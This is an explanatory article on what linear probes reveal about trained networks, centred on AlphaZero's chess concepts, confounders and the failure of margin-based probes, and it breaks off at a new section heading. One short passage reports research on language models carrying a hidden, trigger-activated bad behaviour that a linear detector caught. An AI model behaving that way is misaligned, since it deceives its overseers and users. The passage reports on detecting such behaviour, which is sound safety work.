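# What linear probes can and cannot show about a trained network when concepts are correlated

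## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to find out whether they can read a human concept from it. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. Researchers have used probes on language models, image classifiers and game-playing programs, partly because the method takes little compute and partly because a network's internal numbers come without labels. A successful probe attaches a label to some of those numbers. It is harder to tell whether the label is right, because concepts tend to occur together, and a probe for one concept can succeed by detecting another.

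### Layers, activations and concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies and adds them using the network's parameters, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The numbers in these lists, called activations, differ from one input to the next. The parameters are the same for every input and change only during training. Training runs in many small steps, and engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.

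*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines a network from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network takes in a position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids and passes it through 20 layers, each of which ends in 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 unlabeled activations.

A concept, for the purposes of probing, is a function that people fix in advance and that gives every input a value. If x is a chess position, one such function is

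c(x) = 1 if the player to move can capture the opponent's queen, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts, such as the difference in the number of pawns or a score for how freely the pieces can move, take a range of values. A concept's value depends only on the position, so it is the same for every network, layer and checkpoint, and researchers can compare probes across all of them.

### The probe and its score

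Write z for the activations of one layer on one input. For a concept with a range of values the probe is

g(z) = w·z + b,

where w·z means that each activation gets its own weight and the products are summed, and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept the probe passes the same sum through the logistic function:

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability. The probe classifies an input as "yes" when w·z + b is above zero. The boundary between yes and no is therefore flat, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it, which is why people call a concept a "direction" among the activations.

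We fit the probe by choosing w and b to make its errors small on a set of examples with known concept values. For a regression, the usual error is the mean squared difference between g(z) and c(x). For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Many researchers add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to zero and gives a sparse probe, one that relies on few activations.

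A probe with 16,384 weights can fit accidents of its examples, so researchers score it on a held-out test set, that is, on inputs that played no part in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions, fitted each probe for a continuous concept on 100,000 positions, tuned the penalty on another 30,000 and tested on a further 30,000. For continuous concepts the score is the coefficient of determination,

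R² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where both sums run over the test set and c̄ is the concept's average there. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives the average every time scores 0, and one that does worse than the average has a negative score. An R² of 0.6 means that the squared error is 40 per cent of what the average alone would leave.

Accuracy can be misleading for yes/no concepts, because many are rare. If the queen can be captured in 5 positions out of 100, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time without detecting the concept at all. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the "yes" cases and the accuracy on the "no" cases, which gives this probe 50 per cent. McGrath and colleagues got the same effect by building test sets with equal numbers of both. They then rescaled the accuracy (twice the accuracy, minus 1) so that guessing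 scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They also acknowledge that no particular score between 0 and 1 marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

### Why a score can rise when information cannot

A high score means that the information is in this layer. For a concept of this kind, we learn very little from this, because x determines c(x), so the input already contained all the information.

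Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(C; Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about C. If Z₁ is computed from the input X, and Z₂ from Z₁ alone, the data processing inequality holds:

I(C; X) ≥ I(C; Z₁) ≥ I(C; Z₂).

A layer can keep or lose information about the concept but cannot add any, yet probe scores often rise from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found that the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block they probed. They explain that later layers can put the same information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which holds everything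 in the picture but which a person could not read quickly enough to escape the lion.

A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations predicts a concept, so its score can rise even when the layer adds no information. Suppose each side in a chess position has exactly one bishop, and the concept is "the bishops stand on squares of opposite colour". Let p be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let q be the same for Black's. The concept is true when p and q differ. If the four combinations are equally common, a linear regression on p and q has an R² of exactly 0, although p and q together determine the concept. Now suppose a layer also computes h = max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only when both bishops are on light squares. Then p + q − 2h equals the concept in all four cases, so a linear probe on p, q and h has an R² of 1, although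 h contains no information beyond what p and q already provide.

An untrained network can also produce some of this effect. Alain and Bengio found that, on handwritten digits, the layers of a network with random parameters reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with scores on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network.

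### Why the probe is kept simple

The bishop example also shows why researchers prefer weak probes. A probe that was a neural network could compute h itself. It would score 1 on the raw board and on any layer that kept the bishops' positions, so the researcher could not tell from the score whether the network had computed h.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, disagree with the preference for simple probes. They argue that if the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, one should always use the best-performing probe, however complicated. The mutual information I(C; Z) equals H(C) − H(C|Z), the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty after. A probe's cross-entropy can never fall below H(C|Z), so H(C) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe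 with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, whether or not it is simple.

The argument is correct, but it leads to a conclusion that undercuts the aim. The paper proves that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that different sentences give different activations, which is nearly always so. A perfect probe would therefore teach us about the language and nothing about the network. The paper also compares BERT, a language model, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate of information in only five. In some of the others, its estimated gain over fastText was negative, which the theory rules out. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data, so even its powerful probes were partly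 measuring how easy the information was to extract. It recommends that the field define "ease of extraction" and study that.

Linearity is one rough definition of how easily a concept can be extracted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes another, proposed by Voita and Titov in 2020, which considers both a probe's final performance and the effort needed to reach it, such as the amount of training data. Restricting a probe can make it miss information that the network contains. The survey reports a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so a low linear score does not show that the network lacks the concept. A sparse probe can also miss information. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one for each square of a chessboard, that are each active when a capturable queen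 is on that square. A sparse probe might use only the activations for squares where queens are most often lost and miss capturable queens elsewhere.

### Decodable, represented, used

Three different claims hide behind the phrase "the network has the concept", and the capturable queen can illustrate all of them.

The concept is decodable if a probe predicts it well on positions outside the probe's training set. This is the only one of the three that a test score establishes directly.

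A network represents a concept if its activations change with the concept itself, and not only with something correlated with it. Suppose only a rook attacks the queen, along an open file. If a pawn is placed between them, the queen is still on the same square but can no longer be captured. If the activations the probe relies on shift accordingly, that is evidence that the network represents whether the queen is attacked. If they don't change, the probe may have been detecting the queen's position instead.

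A network uses a representation if its output depends on it. A chess network might represent that the queen can be captured but choose its move without using that representation. Testing this requires changing the relevant activations and checking whether the network's preferred move changes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a network must use information in order to represent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry to perform its task. The reply is that this ties every representation to a particular task and so loses generality. When interpreting probe results, it is safer to use separate terms for decodability and use, since either can be present with little or none of the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image networks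 that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' locations influenced the network's count, although probes could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes decoded the count accurately from those locations, but the activations there no longer influenced the network's answer.

### Correlated concepts, entangled concepts and confounders

Concepts are correlated when their values vary together in the data used to train or test the probe. For example, chess queens are easier to attack in some parts of the board than in others, so in ordinary games "the queen can be captured" is correlated with "the queen is on one of those squares". This correlation is a property of the collection of positions, and a different collection could remove it.

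Entangled concepts are a harder case because definitions or rules link them, so no choice of data can separate them completely. Some links are arithmetic. For example, the chess engine Stockfish computes its total score for threats as White's score minus Black's, so the total cannot change while both parts stay fixed. Other links come from the rules of chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, which shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would leave the king in check, so one cannot switch off "the queen can be captured" without switching on "in check".

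A confounder is a different property, correlated with the concept, that the probe may be detecting instead. The queen's square is a confounder in the example above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example from language, where a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech and a probe for part of speech can exploit that correlation. Testing on held-out data does not rule out a confounder, because the test set normally comes from the same source as the training examples and contains the same correlation. A probe that relies on the confounder therefore does just as well on the new inputs. McGrath and colleagues say of their own results that a high score does not show whether a probe has detected the concept or a confounder.

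### From thermometers to hypotheses

In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the classifiers could predict. Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probes" for their linear classifiers in 2016 and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used a probe's weights to define a concept activation vector. They trained a linear classifier to separate, say, pictures of stripes from random pictures, took the direction v perpendicular to its boundary, and computed how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along v. This is a step towards testing whether the network uses a concept, rather than only whether the concept can be decoded, but v still depends on whatever the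 classifier picked up. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits.

Belinkov's main objection in the 2022 critical survey *Probing Classifiers* was that nothing in the probing procedure connects the probe's success with the network's own output. Researchers train the network for one task, freeze it, and train the probe for another. Belinkov thought that absolute claims about what a representation contains were hard to defend, but that relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, could be defended if the controls were good.

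The review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is stricter. It argues that because probes detect correlations, researchers should use them only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, and should then test those hypotheses, for example by intervening on the activations. It also calls for test data from outside the probe's training distribution, because a probe with so many activations to choose from will easily find a spurious correlation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes the same position but treats detection as a separate purpose. It cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on language models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off, where a simple linear detector ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time. A monitor like this can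 rely on a correlation alone, as long as the correlation holds in the inputs it screens.

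## How did probes track the learning of chess concepts in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so if a probe finds king safety in its activations, imitation cannot be the reason. A language model can pick up human categories from the human writing it trains on, so finding them with a probe is not very surprising. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls AlphaZero an ideal test on these grounds. The probing still relies on human chess, because McGrath and colleagues took both their concepts and their test positions from it.

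### The network and its training

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the game's result. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search, so the move it gives the highest probability is not always the one AlphaZero would play.

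Each of the 20 layers is a residual block. It computes a correction and adds it to the activations it received:

z′ = z + f(z),

where z is what the block receives and z′ is what it passes on. Because of the addition, information stays in the activations unless a later correction disturbs it. A concept that becomes decodable at layer 8 will often still be decodable at layer 20, even if no block in between does anything with it.

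Training started from random parameters and ran for a million steps. Throughout, the program played against itself and stored each position with the move probabilities from its search and the result of the game. Each step adjusted the parameters to better predict these probabilities and results for a batch of 4,096 stored positions. Every 1,000 steps, the program started using an updated copy of the network to play, so the games improved as the network did.

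### From one concept to a what-when-where plot

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine released in 2016. Its programmers wrote its evaluation by hand from named terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, each of which is a formula that anyone can run on any position. In version 12, released in 2020, a neural network replaced the handwritten evaluation as Stockfish's main evaluator. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of another chess network, gives this change as the reason researchers go back to version 8. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square (the "bishop pair") or has a pawn pinned to the king.

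The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and used the same positions for every checkpoint. AlphaZero's own games changed during training, which would have made scores hard to compare because R² depends on how much a concept varies in the data. Suppose a probe's mean squared error is 0.5 at two checkpoints, but the concept's variance is 1 in the early games and 2 in the late ones. R² would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 although the probe had become no more accurate. With fixed positions, the concept's values stay the same, so any change in the score has to come from the activations. However, any correlation between concepts in the human games is also present in the data behind every point of every plot.

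For one concept, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run all the positions through one checkpoint and record the activations of one layer.
2. On the training positions, find the weights w that minimise the average of (g(z) − c(x))² plus λ·Σ|wᵢ|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. McGrath and colleagues used the squared error for yes/no concepts too, with the logistic function inside g.
3. Choose λ on the validation positions and score the resulting probe on the test positions.
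4. Do the same for every other layer and checkpoint, and plot the scores as a surface over layer and training step.

The result is a what-when-where plot, which shows when in training and where in the network each concept becomes decodable. Balancing left the rarer yes/no concepts with less data, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

Two controls test for trivial explanations of a high score. The first compares the score with that of a probe on the raw input. The second trains a probe on random labels, unrelated to the position, to check whether 16,384 weights are flexible enough to produce a good test score on their own. That probe scored zero at every layer and checkpoint, so they are not. The version of the paper published in 2022 also uses the untrained network, at step 0, as a baseline. None of these controls addresses correlated concepts. Random labels are not correlated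 with anything in the position, so a probe that relies on a confounder passes the second control as easily as one that relies on the concept itself.

The published version also relates the score to predictive V-information, which measures how much information a limited observer can extract. If the observer can use only linear functions, this quantity is proportional to the best achievable R².

### What the plots show

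For many concepts, the probe's score stays low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rises steeply through the early layers and levels off, typically by layer 10. The probe for Stockfish's total score follows this pattern, and McGrath and colleagues obtain an R² above 0.75 after 10 layers from 64,000 steps onwards.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" infers from the plateau in probe accuracy that the network has finished computing these concepts halfway through, and that the later blocks select moves or compute things missing from its list of concepts. That seems plausible, but the plateau is weak evidence for it. A residual network carries information forward by default, so the plateau would look the same whether or not the later blocks used the concepts.

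Some concepts take more layers or more training to become clear. The concept "the opponent threatens mate in one" requires looking a move ahead, and its probe improves all the way through the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* cites the earlier finding that the bishop pair is clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers.

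Falls in probe scores are harder to explain than rises. Scores for threats, for the difference in piece counts and for imbalance (Stockfish's bonus for particular combinations of pieces, above all the bishop pair) peak in early layers and decline in later ones. Stockfish's material score also becomes less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. In a residual network, a decline means that later blocks have added something the probe cannot subtract. The network may be discarding a quantity it no longer needs, or replacing it with a better version that Stockfish's formula matches less well. For threats, the fit with Stockfish's formula improved early in training and then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger, which favours the second explanation. A few pawn concepts never became decodable in any layer, but this is weak evidence that the network lacked them, because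 a sparse probe can miss a concept whose representation is spread across the board.

McGrath and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start and got similar plots, so the pattern does not depend on a single run. But similar plots do not imply similar play. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two of four fully trained networks assigned about 90 per cent probability to the Berlin defence, while the other two assigned it less than 8 per cent and ranked a pawn move higher.

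Some evidence on the order of learning also comes from methods other than probes. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The network at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a solid grasp of material that the earlier network lacked. The 64,000-step network then won 79 games against the 32,000-step one, drew 20 and lost one. He thought the main difference was king safety, but said the later network seemed somewhat stronger in every respect. Between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network also adopted most of the standard openings. These observations support the broad claim that the network learned a lot about chess in a short period. They are less useful for studying individual concepts, because so much improved at once.

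### The positions the probe got most wrong

The errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score are more informative than its successes. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 out of 30,000. They used the probe at its most accurate, at layer 10 after a million steps. In 12 of these positions, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. The published version specifies that White could recapture the queen as part of an exchange.

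Suppose the players have equal material and Black's queen has just captured White's. White is down a queen, worth about nine pawns, until it recaptures on the next move. Stockfish's evaluation function can count the pieces as they stand because Stockfish's search continues through exchanges before using the evaluation. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues propose that the probe mispredicts Stockfish's score because the activations reflect the position after the exchange, while the score reflects the position partway through it.

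If this explanation is right, the probe for Stockfish's score was actually measuring AlphaZero's estimate of how the position would turn out. The two quantities nearly coincide in quiet positions, and most positions in the test set are quiet enough for the probe to reach an R² above 0.75. AlphaZero's estimate is then a confounder in the strict sense. The R² did not reveal it, and it became visible only in the few positions where the two quantities differ widely.

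The 12 positions do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that regression predictions are less extreme than their targets. With an R² of 0.75, a least-squares probe recovers on average about three quarters of a target's distance from the mean, so when Stockfish scores White as nine pawns down, the probe will tend to predict a deficit of less than seven. Good players rarely play on for long after losing a queen for nothing, so the positions in which White is a whole queen down will mostly be in the middle of an exchange. These positions would produce the largest errors even if the network did not look ahead. Positions in which White has permanently lost the queen would distinguish the two explanations. If the network looks ahead, the probe should be much more accurate on those than on exchanges in progress with the same Stockfish score.

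### Predicting the network's evaluation from concepts

Decoding a concept at layer 10 leaves open whether the concept matters to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. McGrath and colleagues approached this with a separate regression that bypasses the activations and predicts the network's value output from the concepts themselves:

v̂(x) = tanh(w₁c₁(x) + … + w_N c_N(x) + b).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, as the last step of the network's own value computation does. For each checkpoint, they chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between v̂ and v over 100,000 positions.

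The first regression used only differences in piece counts. Measured in pawns, the weights for knight, bishop, rook and queen approached the values in chess textbooks (3, 3, 5 and 9) after about 128,000 steps. The second regression used six of Stockfish's broader terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space (how much of the centre a side controls) were significant from 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant after 8,000 steps but were substantial only from 32,000, about when the what-when-where plots for these concepts rise. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon disappeared.

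It is tempting to read this as the order in which AlphaZero began to care about each concept. The weights do not support that reading when the concepts are correlated. Take king safety and mobility, both scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of ρ. Suppose the network's value depends on neither of them. It equals some third property u, such as the number of open lines towards the enemy king, also scaled to variance 1, which has correlation r₁ with king safety and r₂ with mobility. Least squares then gives king safety the weight

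w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²),

and mobility the same expression with r₁ and r₂ exchanged. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, each concept gets a weight of 0.4. As the network learned u, both weights would rise, and the chart would look exactly like a network acquiring king safety and mobility.

Stronger correlation also makes the weights unstable. If ρ is 0.95, r₁ is 0.62 and r₂ is 0.58, both concepts predict the value almost equally well, but their weights are 0.71 and −0.09. A slightly different sample of positions could reverse them. The regression in the paper minimises absolute error and passes through tanh, so these formulas do not hold for it exactly, but it has the same weakness. The paper's confidence intervals do not help much with the hidden property u, because they cover three training runs with three samples each, and u would distort the weights in the same direction in all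 of them.

The conclusion about imbalance is better supported than the others because two kinds of evidence support it. Its weight in the regression is close to zero, and a probe cannot recover it from the last layer, which the network uses to compute its value. McGrath and colleagues call this consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. Without the regression, a decline in decodability in later layers would not be enough to support this conclusion, because material also becomes less decodable there late in training, even though it strongly predicts the network's value.

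### The same probes on other chess networks

DeepMind has not released the AlphaZero network, and McGrath and colleagues describe sharing its parameters as technically infeasible. Researchers outside the company therefore cannot rerun these experiments and have had to find substitutes.

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained small self-play agents on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. No archive of human games exists for such boards, so they took positions from games between checkpoints and added noise to the choice of moves for variety. Each concept had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples. In the smaller agent, material advantage became decodable first, then threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 rounds of training, then available checkmates after about 50. This order is broadly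 similar to AlphaZero's. But "in check" stayed only weakly decodable throughout, although the agent had learned to hold the draw that perfect play gives. Either an agent can play this game well without a linear representation of check, or the probe missed it. The probe may well have missed it, because Hammersborg and Strümke did not tune the penalty strength for each concept.

In the 6 × 6 agent, by contrast, probes could decode material advantage and available checkmates before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the agent's larger size and its residual connections, which carry the input through the network even when the parameters are random. Without the plot's first column, which shows the untrained network, a reader would have concluded that both concepts became decodable through training.

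The closest replication uses Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains AlphaZero-style networks and publishes its checkpoints. One family of its networks has AlphaZero's architecture, with 20 residual blocks. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) probed 12 checkpoints for eight yes/no concepts and a random target, and reported a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The number of games between checkpoints varies in Leela's training, so they could compare the shapes of the plots and the order of events, but not the training steps at which those events occurred. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar results for AlphaZero-style agents in the board game Hex.

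In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the small neural network that evaluates positions in Stockfish 14.1, which is a good comparison because it also retained a handwritten evaluation. They fitted probes to the raw input and to the first hidden layer, using a penalty on squared weights that shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Every concept was easier to decode from the hidden layer. The score for "winnable", a correction for endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed.

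Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handwritten king-safety term agreed poorly with the network by every measure they tried. But when they inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed sharply, the network generally judged attacks on the king better. They conclude that the network has its own, more effective way of assessing king safety. A low probe score for "king safety" may therefore mean that a programmer's formula was crude. A crude formula could also explain the declining threats score in AlphaZero.

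They also disagree with the earlier work's explanation for AlphaZero's look-ahead, which, as they read it, was that the network learned moves and evaluations together. But Stockfish's network learns only evaluations, and it still recognises forks and mating attacks without search.

To measure how much each concept contributes to the network's evaluation, Pálsson and Björnsson supplement regression weights with Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the gain in R² from adding it to a regression, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts. Material scored 0.412 for the network and king safety 0.019, compared with 0.573 and 0.086 for the handwritten evaluation. Shapley values are steadier than weights when concepts overlap, but two concepts with identical values get equal credit even if the network depends on only one. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Shapley values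 for R² should add up to the R² of the full regression, but the network's add up to about 0.75, while the paper reports that all the handwritten terms together explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. In another regression, Pálsson and Björnsson left out material and imbalance because these overlapped with the piece counts. That makes the remaining weights easier to interpret, but it works only when the researcher knows in advance which concepts overlap.

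More recent work studies other architectures and relies somewhat less on layer-by-layer probes. Leela's current networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one with 15 layers that processes the board as a sequence of 64 squares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* keeps the Stockfish 8 concepts but fits no probe to them. It uses the move probabilities at each layer to calculate how much a concept's value would change, on average, if the network chose its move from them. Unlike a probe, this connects the concept to behaviour. Correlation is still a problem, because moves that win material often also create threats or expose the enemy king, so a preference for any of these will show up in the measurements of the others.

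McGrath and colleagues concluded from the plateaus that their human concepts covered mainly the earlier layers of AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searches AlphaZero for sparse linear directions without starting from human labels. It accepts a direction as a concept only if another AI agent can learn it from example positions, which is a harder test than predicting a label on held-out positions. Four leading grandmasters then studied puzzles built from the results.

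*Playing Dumb* (2026) provides the clearest sign that chess behaviour can change while decodable chess knowledge stays much the same. It probes Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human players' moves given their skill level. For each of 172 concepts, it trains separate sparse probes at 11 skill levels, from below 1100 on the rating scale to 2000 and above, using the same balanced positions. Accuracy stays largely flat across skill levels for king safety, tactics and pawn structure. The network appears to keep the same knowledge available when it imitates a beginner. Because the probes are trained separately at each level, the knowledge could still take a different form at each, but its availability alone cannot explain the difference in play. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* also varies the skill setting with fixed parameters, but looks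 for the source of that difference by disabling parts of the network.

### The warning that came with the method

The agreement among the replications is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the probes learned from similar data. AlphaZero's second run resembles its first, and Leela's plots resemble AlphaZero's, but in each case the probes were trained on ordinary chess positions with the same or very similar concept functions. If capturable queens tend to stand on certain squares in such positions, a probe can use that correlation in all of these networks, and the plots will agree. Only the probes of the small-board agents used very different positions, and those agents differ from AlphaZero in so many other ways that it is unclear how much their agreement shows.

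McGrath and colleagues write that concept-based methods capture correlation, not causation. They say they preferred not to assume a causal graph, since a wrong one would misdescribe the network's mechanism. A network that computes a concept can produce the same what-when-where plot as one that computes only the concept's confounder, so they leave open which of the two their probes have found.

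## How can a probe succeed on a concept the network does not represent?

In the simplest case, a few lines of algebra give the exact score of a probe that detects only a confounder. The score depends only on the correlation between the confounder and the concept.

### The score that correlation alone provides

Let J be the concept a researcher is looking for and K a property correlated with it. Suppose a layer encodes only K, so that every activation is some multiple of K. Any weighted sum of the activations is then a multiple of K too, and a probe for J can only have the form g = wK + b. Scale J and K to have mean 0 and variance 1, and write r for their correlation. The probe's mean squared error is

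E[(J − wK − b)²] = 1 − 2wr + w² + b²,

which is smallest when w = r and b = 0. The error is then 1 − r², and because J has variance 1,

R² = 1 − (1 − r²) = r².

If a layer represents a confounder that has a correlation of 0.8 with a concept, a linear probe for the concept can reach an R² of 0.64 even though the layer does not represent the concept. McGrath and colleagues obtained an R² of about 0.75 for Stockfish's total score. A confounder would need a correlation of about 0.87 with that score to produce this result on its own.

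The same thing happens with yes/no concepts. Suppose the opponent's queen can be captured in 500 of 1,000 positions. It is on the capturing player's half of the board in 450 of those 500 and in 50 of the others. A layer that records only which half the queen is on lets a probe answer correctly in 900 positions, or 90 per cent. If "yes" is 1 and "no" is −1, the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so this is the previous example in another form. A researcher could report the result as 90 per cent accuracy, which sounds the most convincing, as 0.8 on the rescaled accuracy that McGrath and colleagues used, or as an R² of 0.64.

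Balancing the test set doesn't help, because it changes how often the queen can be captured but not how often a capturable queen is on the wrong half of the board.

A probe can also succeed by combining several weak confounders. If a layer encodes several properties that are uncorrelated with each other, the R² of the best linear probe is the sum of their squared correlations with J. Five properties that each have a correlation of 0.4 with J give an R² of 5 × 0.16 = 0.8, although each alone gives only 0.16. AlphaZero's layers have 16,384 activations each, so a probe has many weak correlations to combine. A researcher who checked possible confounders one at a time might reject all of them and wrongly conclude that the probe had found J.

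The formula is exact only when its assumptions hold. Noise in the activations lowers the score below r². If J depends nonlinearly on K and the layer also encodes nonlinear functions of K, the score can be higher than r².

### Why the held-out test gives the same answer

A test set from the same archive has the same correlation, apart from sampling error. If the correlation in the archive is 0.8, its standard error in a random sample of 30,000 positions is roughly (1 − 0.64)/√30,000, or 0.002, so the probe will again score close to 0.64. Collecting more positions from the same archive makes the score more precise, but it doesn't make the probe more likely to have found J.

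### When the layer does represent the concept

In the cases so far, the probe had no better information than K. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can still use K when the layer also represents J perfectly, even under very favourable conditions.

Their result is about classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same boundary if a flat boundary can separate the classes and gradient descent runs long enough.

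Kumar and colleagues assume that the layer has two separate groups of activations. The activations z_p change when someone changes the concept in the input, while the activations z_m serve the network's own task. A weighted sum of z_p alone classifies every training example correctly. The layer stays fixed, its activations are centred on zero, and the probe has no constant term.

The maximum-margin probe that uses only z_p is called the clean probe. If some weighted sum of z_m also correctly classifies the few training examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, then the maximum-margin probe on all the activations gives z_m a nonzero weight, even though accuracy is already 100 per cent without z_m.

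The proof starts with the clean probe and tilts it slightly. Let w_p be the clean probe's weights, scaled so that the nearest examples score exactly 1 or −1, and let ‖w_p‖ be their length. Let e be a direction of length 1 in z_m that classifies those examples correctly. The tilted probe is

g(z) = α(w_p·z_p) + ‖w_p‖√(1 − α²)(e·z_m),

where α is between 0 and 1. The weight vector has the same length for every α, so a larger score in the right direction means a larger distance from the boundary. When α is 1, this is the clean probe. At α = 0.99, the clean part of the score shrinks by only 1 per cent, but the factor √(1 − α²) in front of the new part is already 0.14. For α close enough to 1, every one of the nearest examples gains more from the new part than it loses from the old. Examples further away may lose, but they have some distance to spare. A small enough tilt therefore increases the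 margin, so the clean probe cannot be the one with the largest margin.

Suppose four inputs each have two coordinates, where x is the concept's own feature and y is some other feature. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only x classifies all four correctly, and the nearest examples, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe along (1, 1), which scores an input by (x + y)/√2, also classifies all four correctly. Each example is now at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the boundary, which is the largest margin possible. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives the other feature as much weight as the concept's own feature, even though x alone is enough to separate the examples.

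The other feature in this example has a correlation of exactly zero with the label. It is positive for one positive example and negative for the other. It still affects the probe because it agrees with the label on the two examples nearest to the clean boundary. A researcher could therefore find no correlation over the whole dataset and still get the wrong probe.

The mistake shows up on an input at (1, −2). The concept is present, since the first coordinate is positive, but the probe along (1, 1) gives a negative score and classifies the concept as absent.

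Kumar and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the concept has only one feature. In that case, the maximum-margin probe uses other features only if they classify the nearest examples correctly. So a possible remedy is to add a positive example at (1, −1) and a negative one at (−1, 1). These make the other feature useless near the boundary, and the clean probe again has the largest margin.

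The lemma doesn't establish how large the unwanted weight is, so it could be too small to matter. The lemma also doesn't cover least-squares regression. If a continuous concept is an exact weighted sum of its own activations, and the other activations cannot reproduce any part of that sum, ordinary least squares will recover those weights and assign zero to the rest. A penalty on the weights removes this guarantee, because using a strong activation for K can incur a smaller penalty than using a faint one for J. The penalty in the AlphaZero probes could have had this effect.

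### Varying the correlation in text

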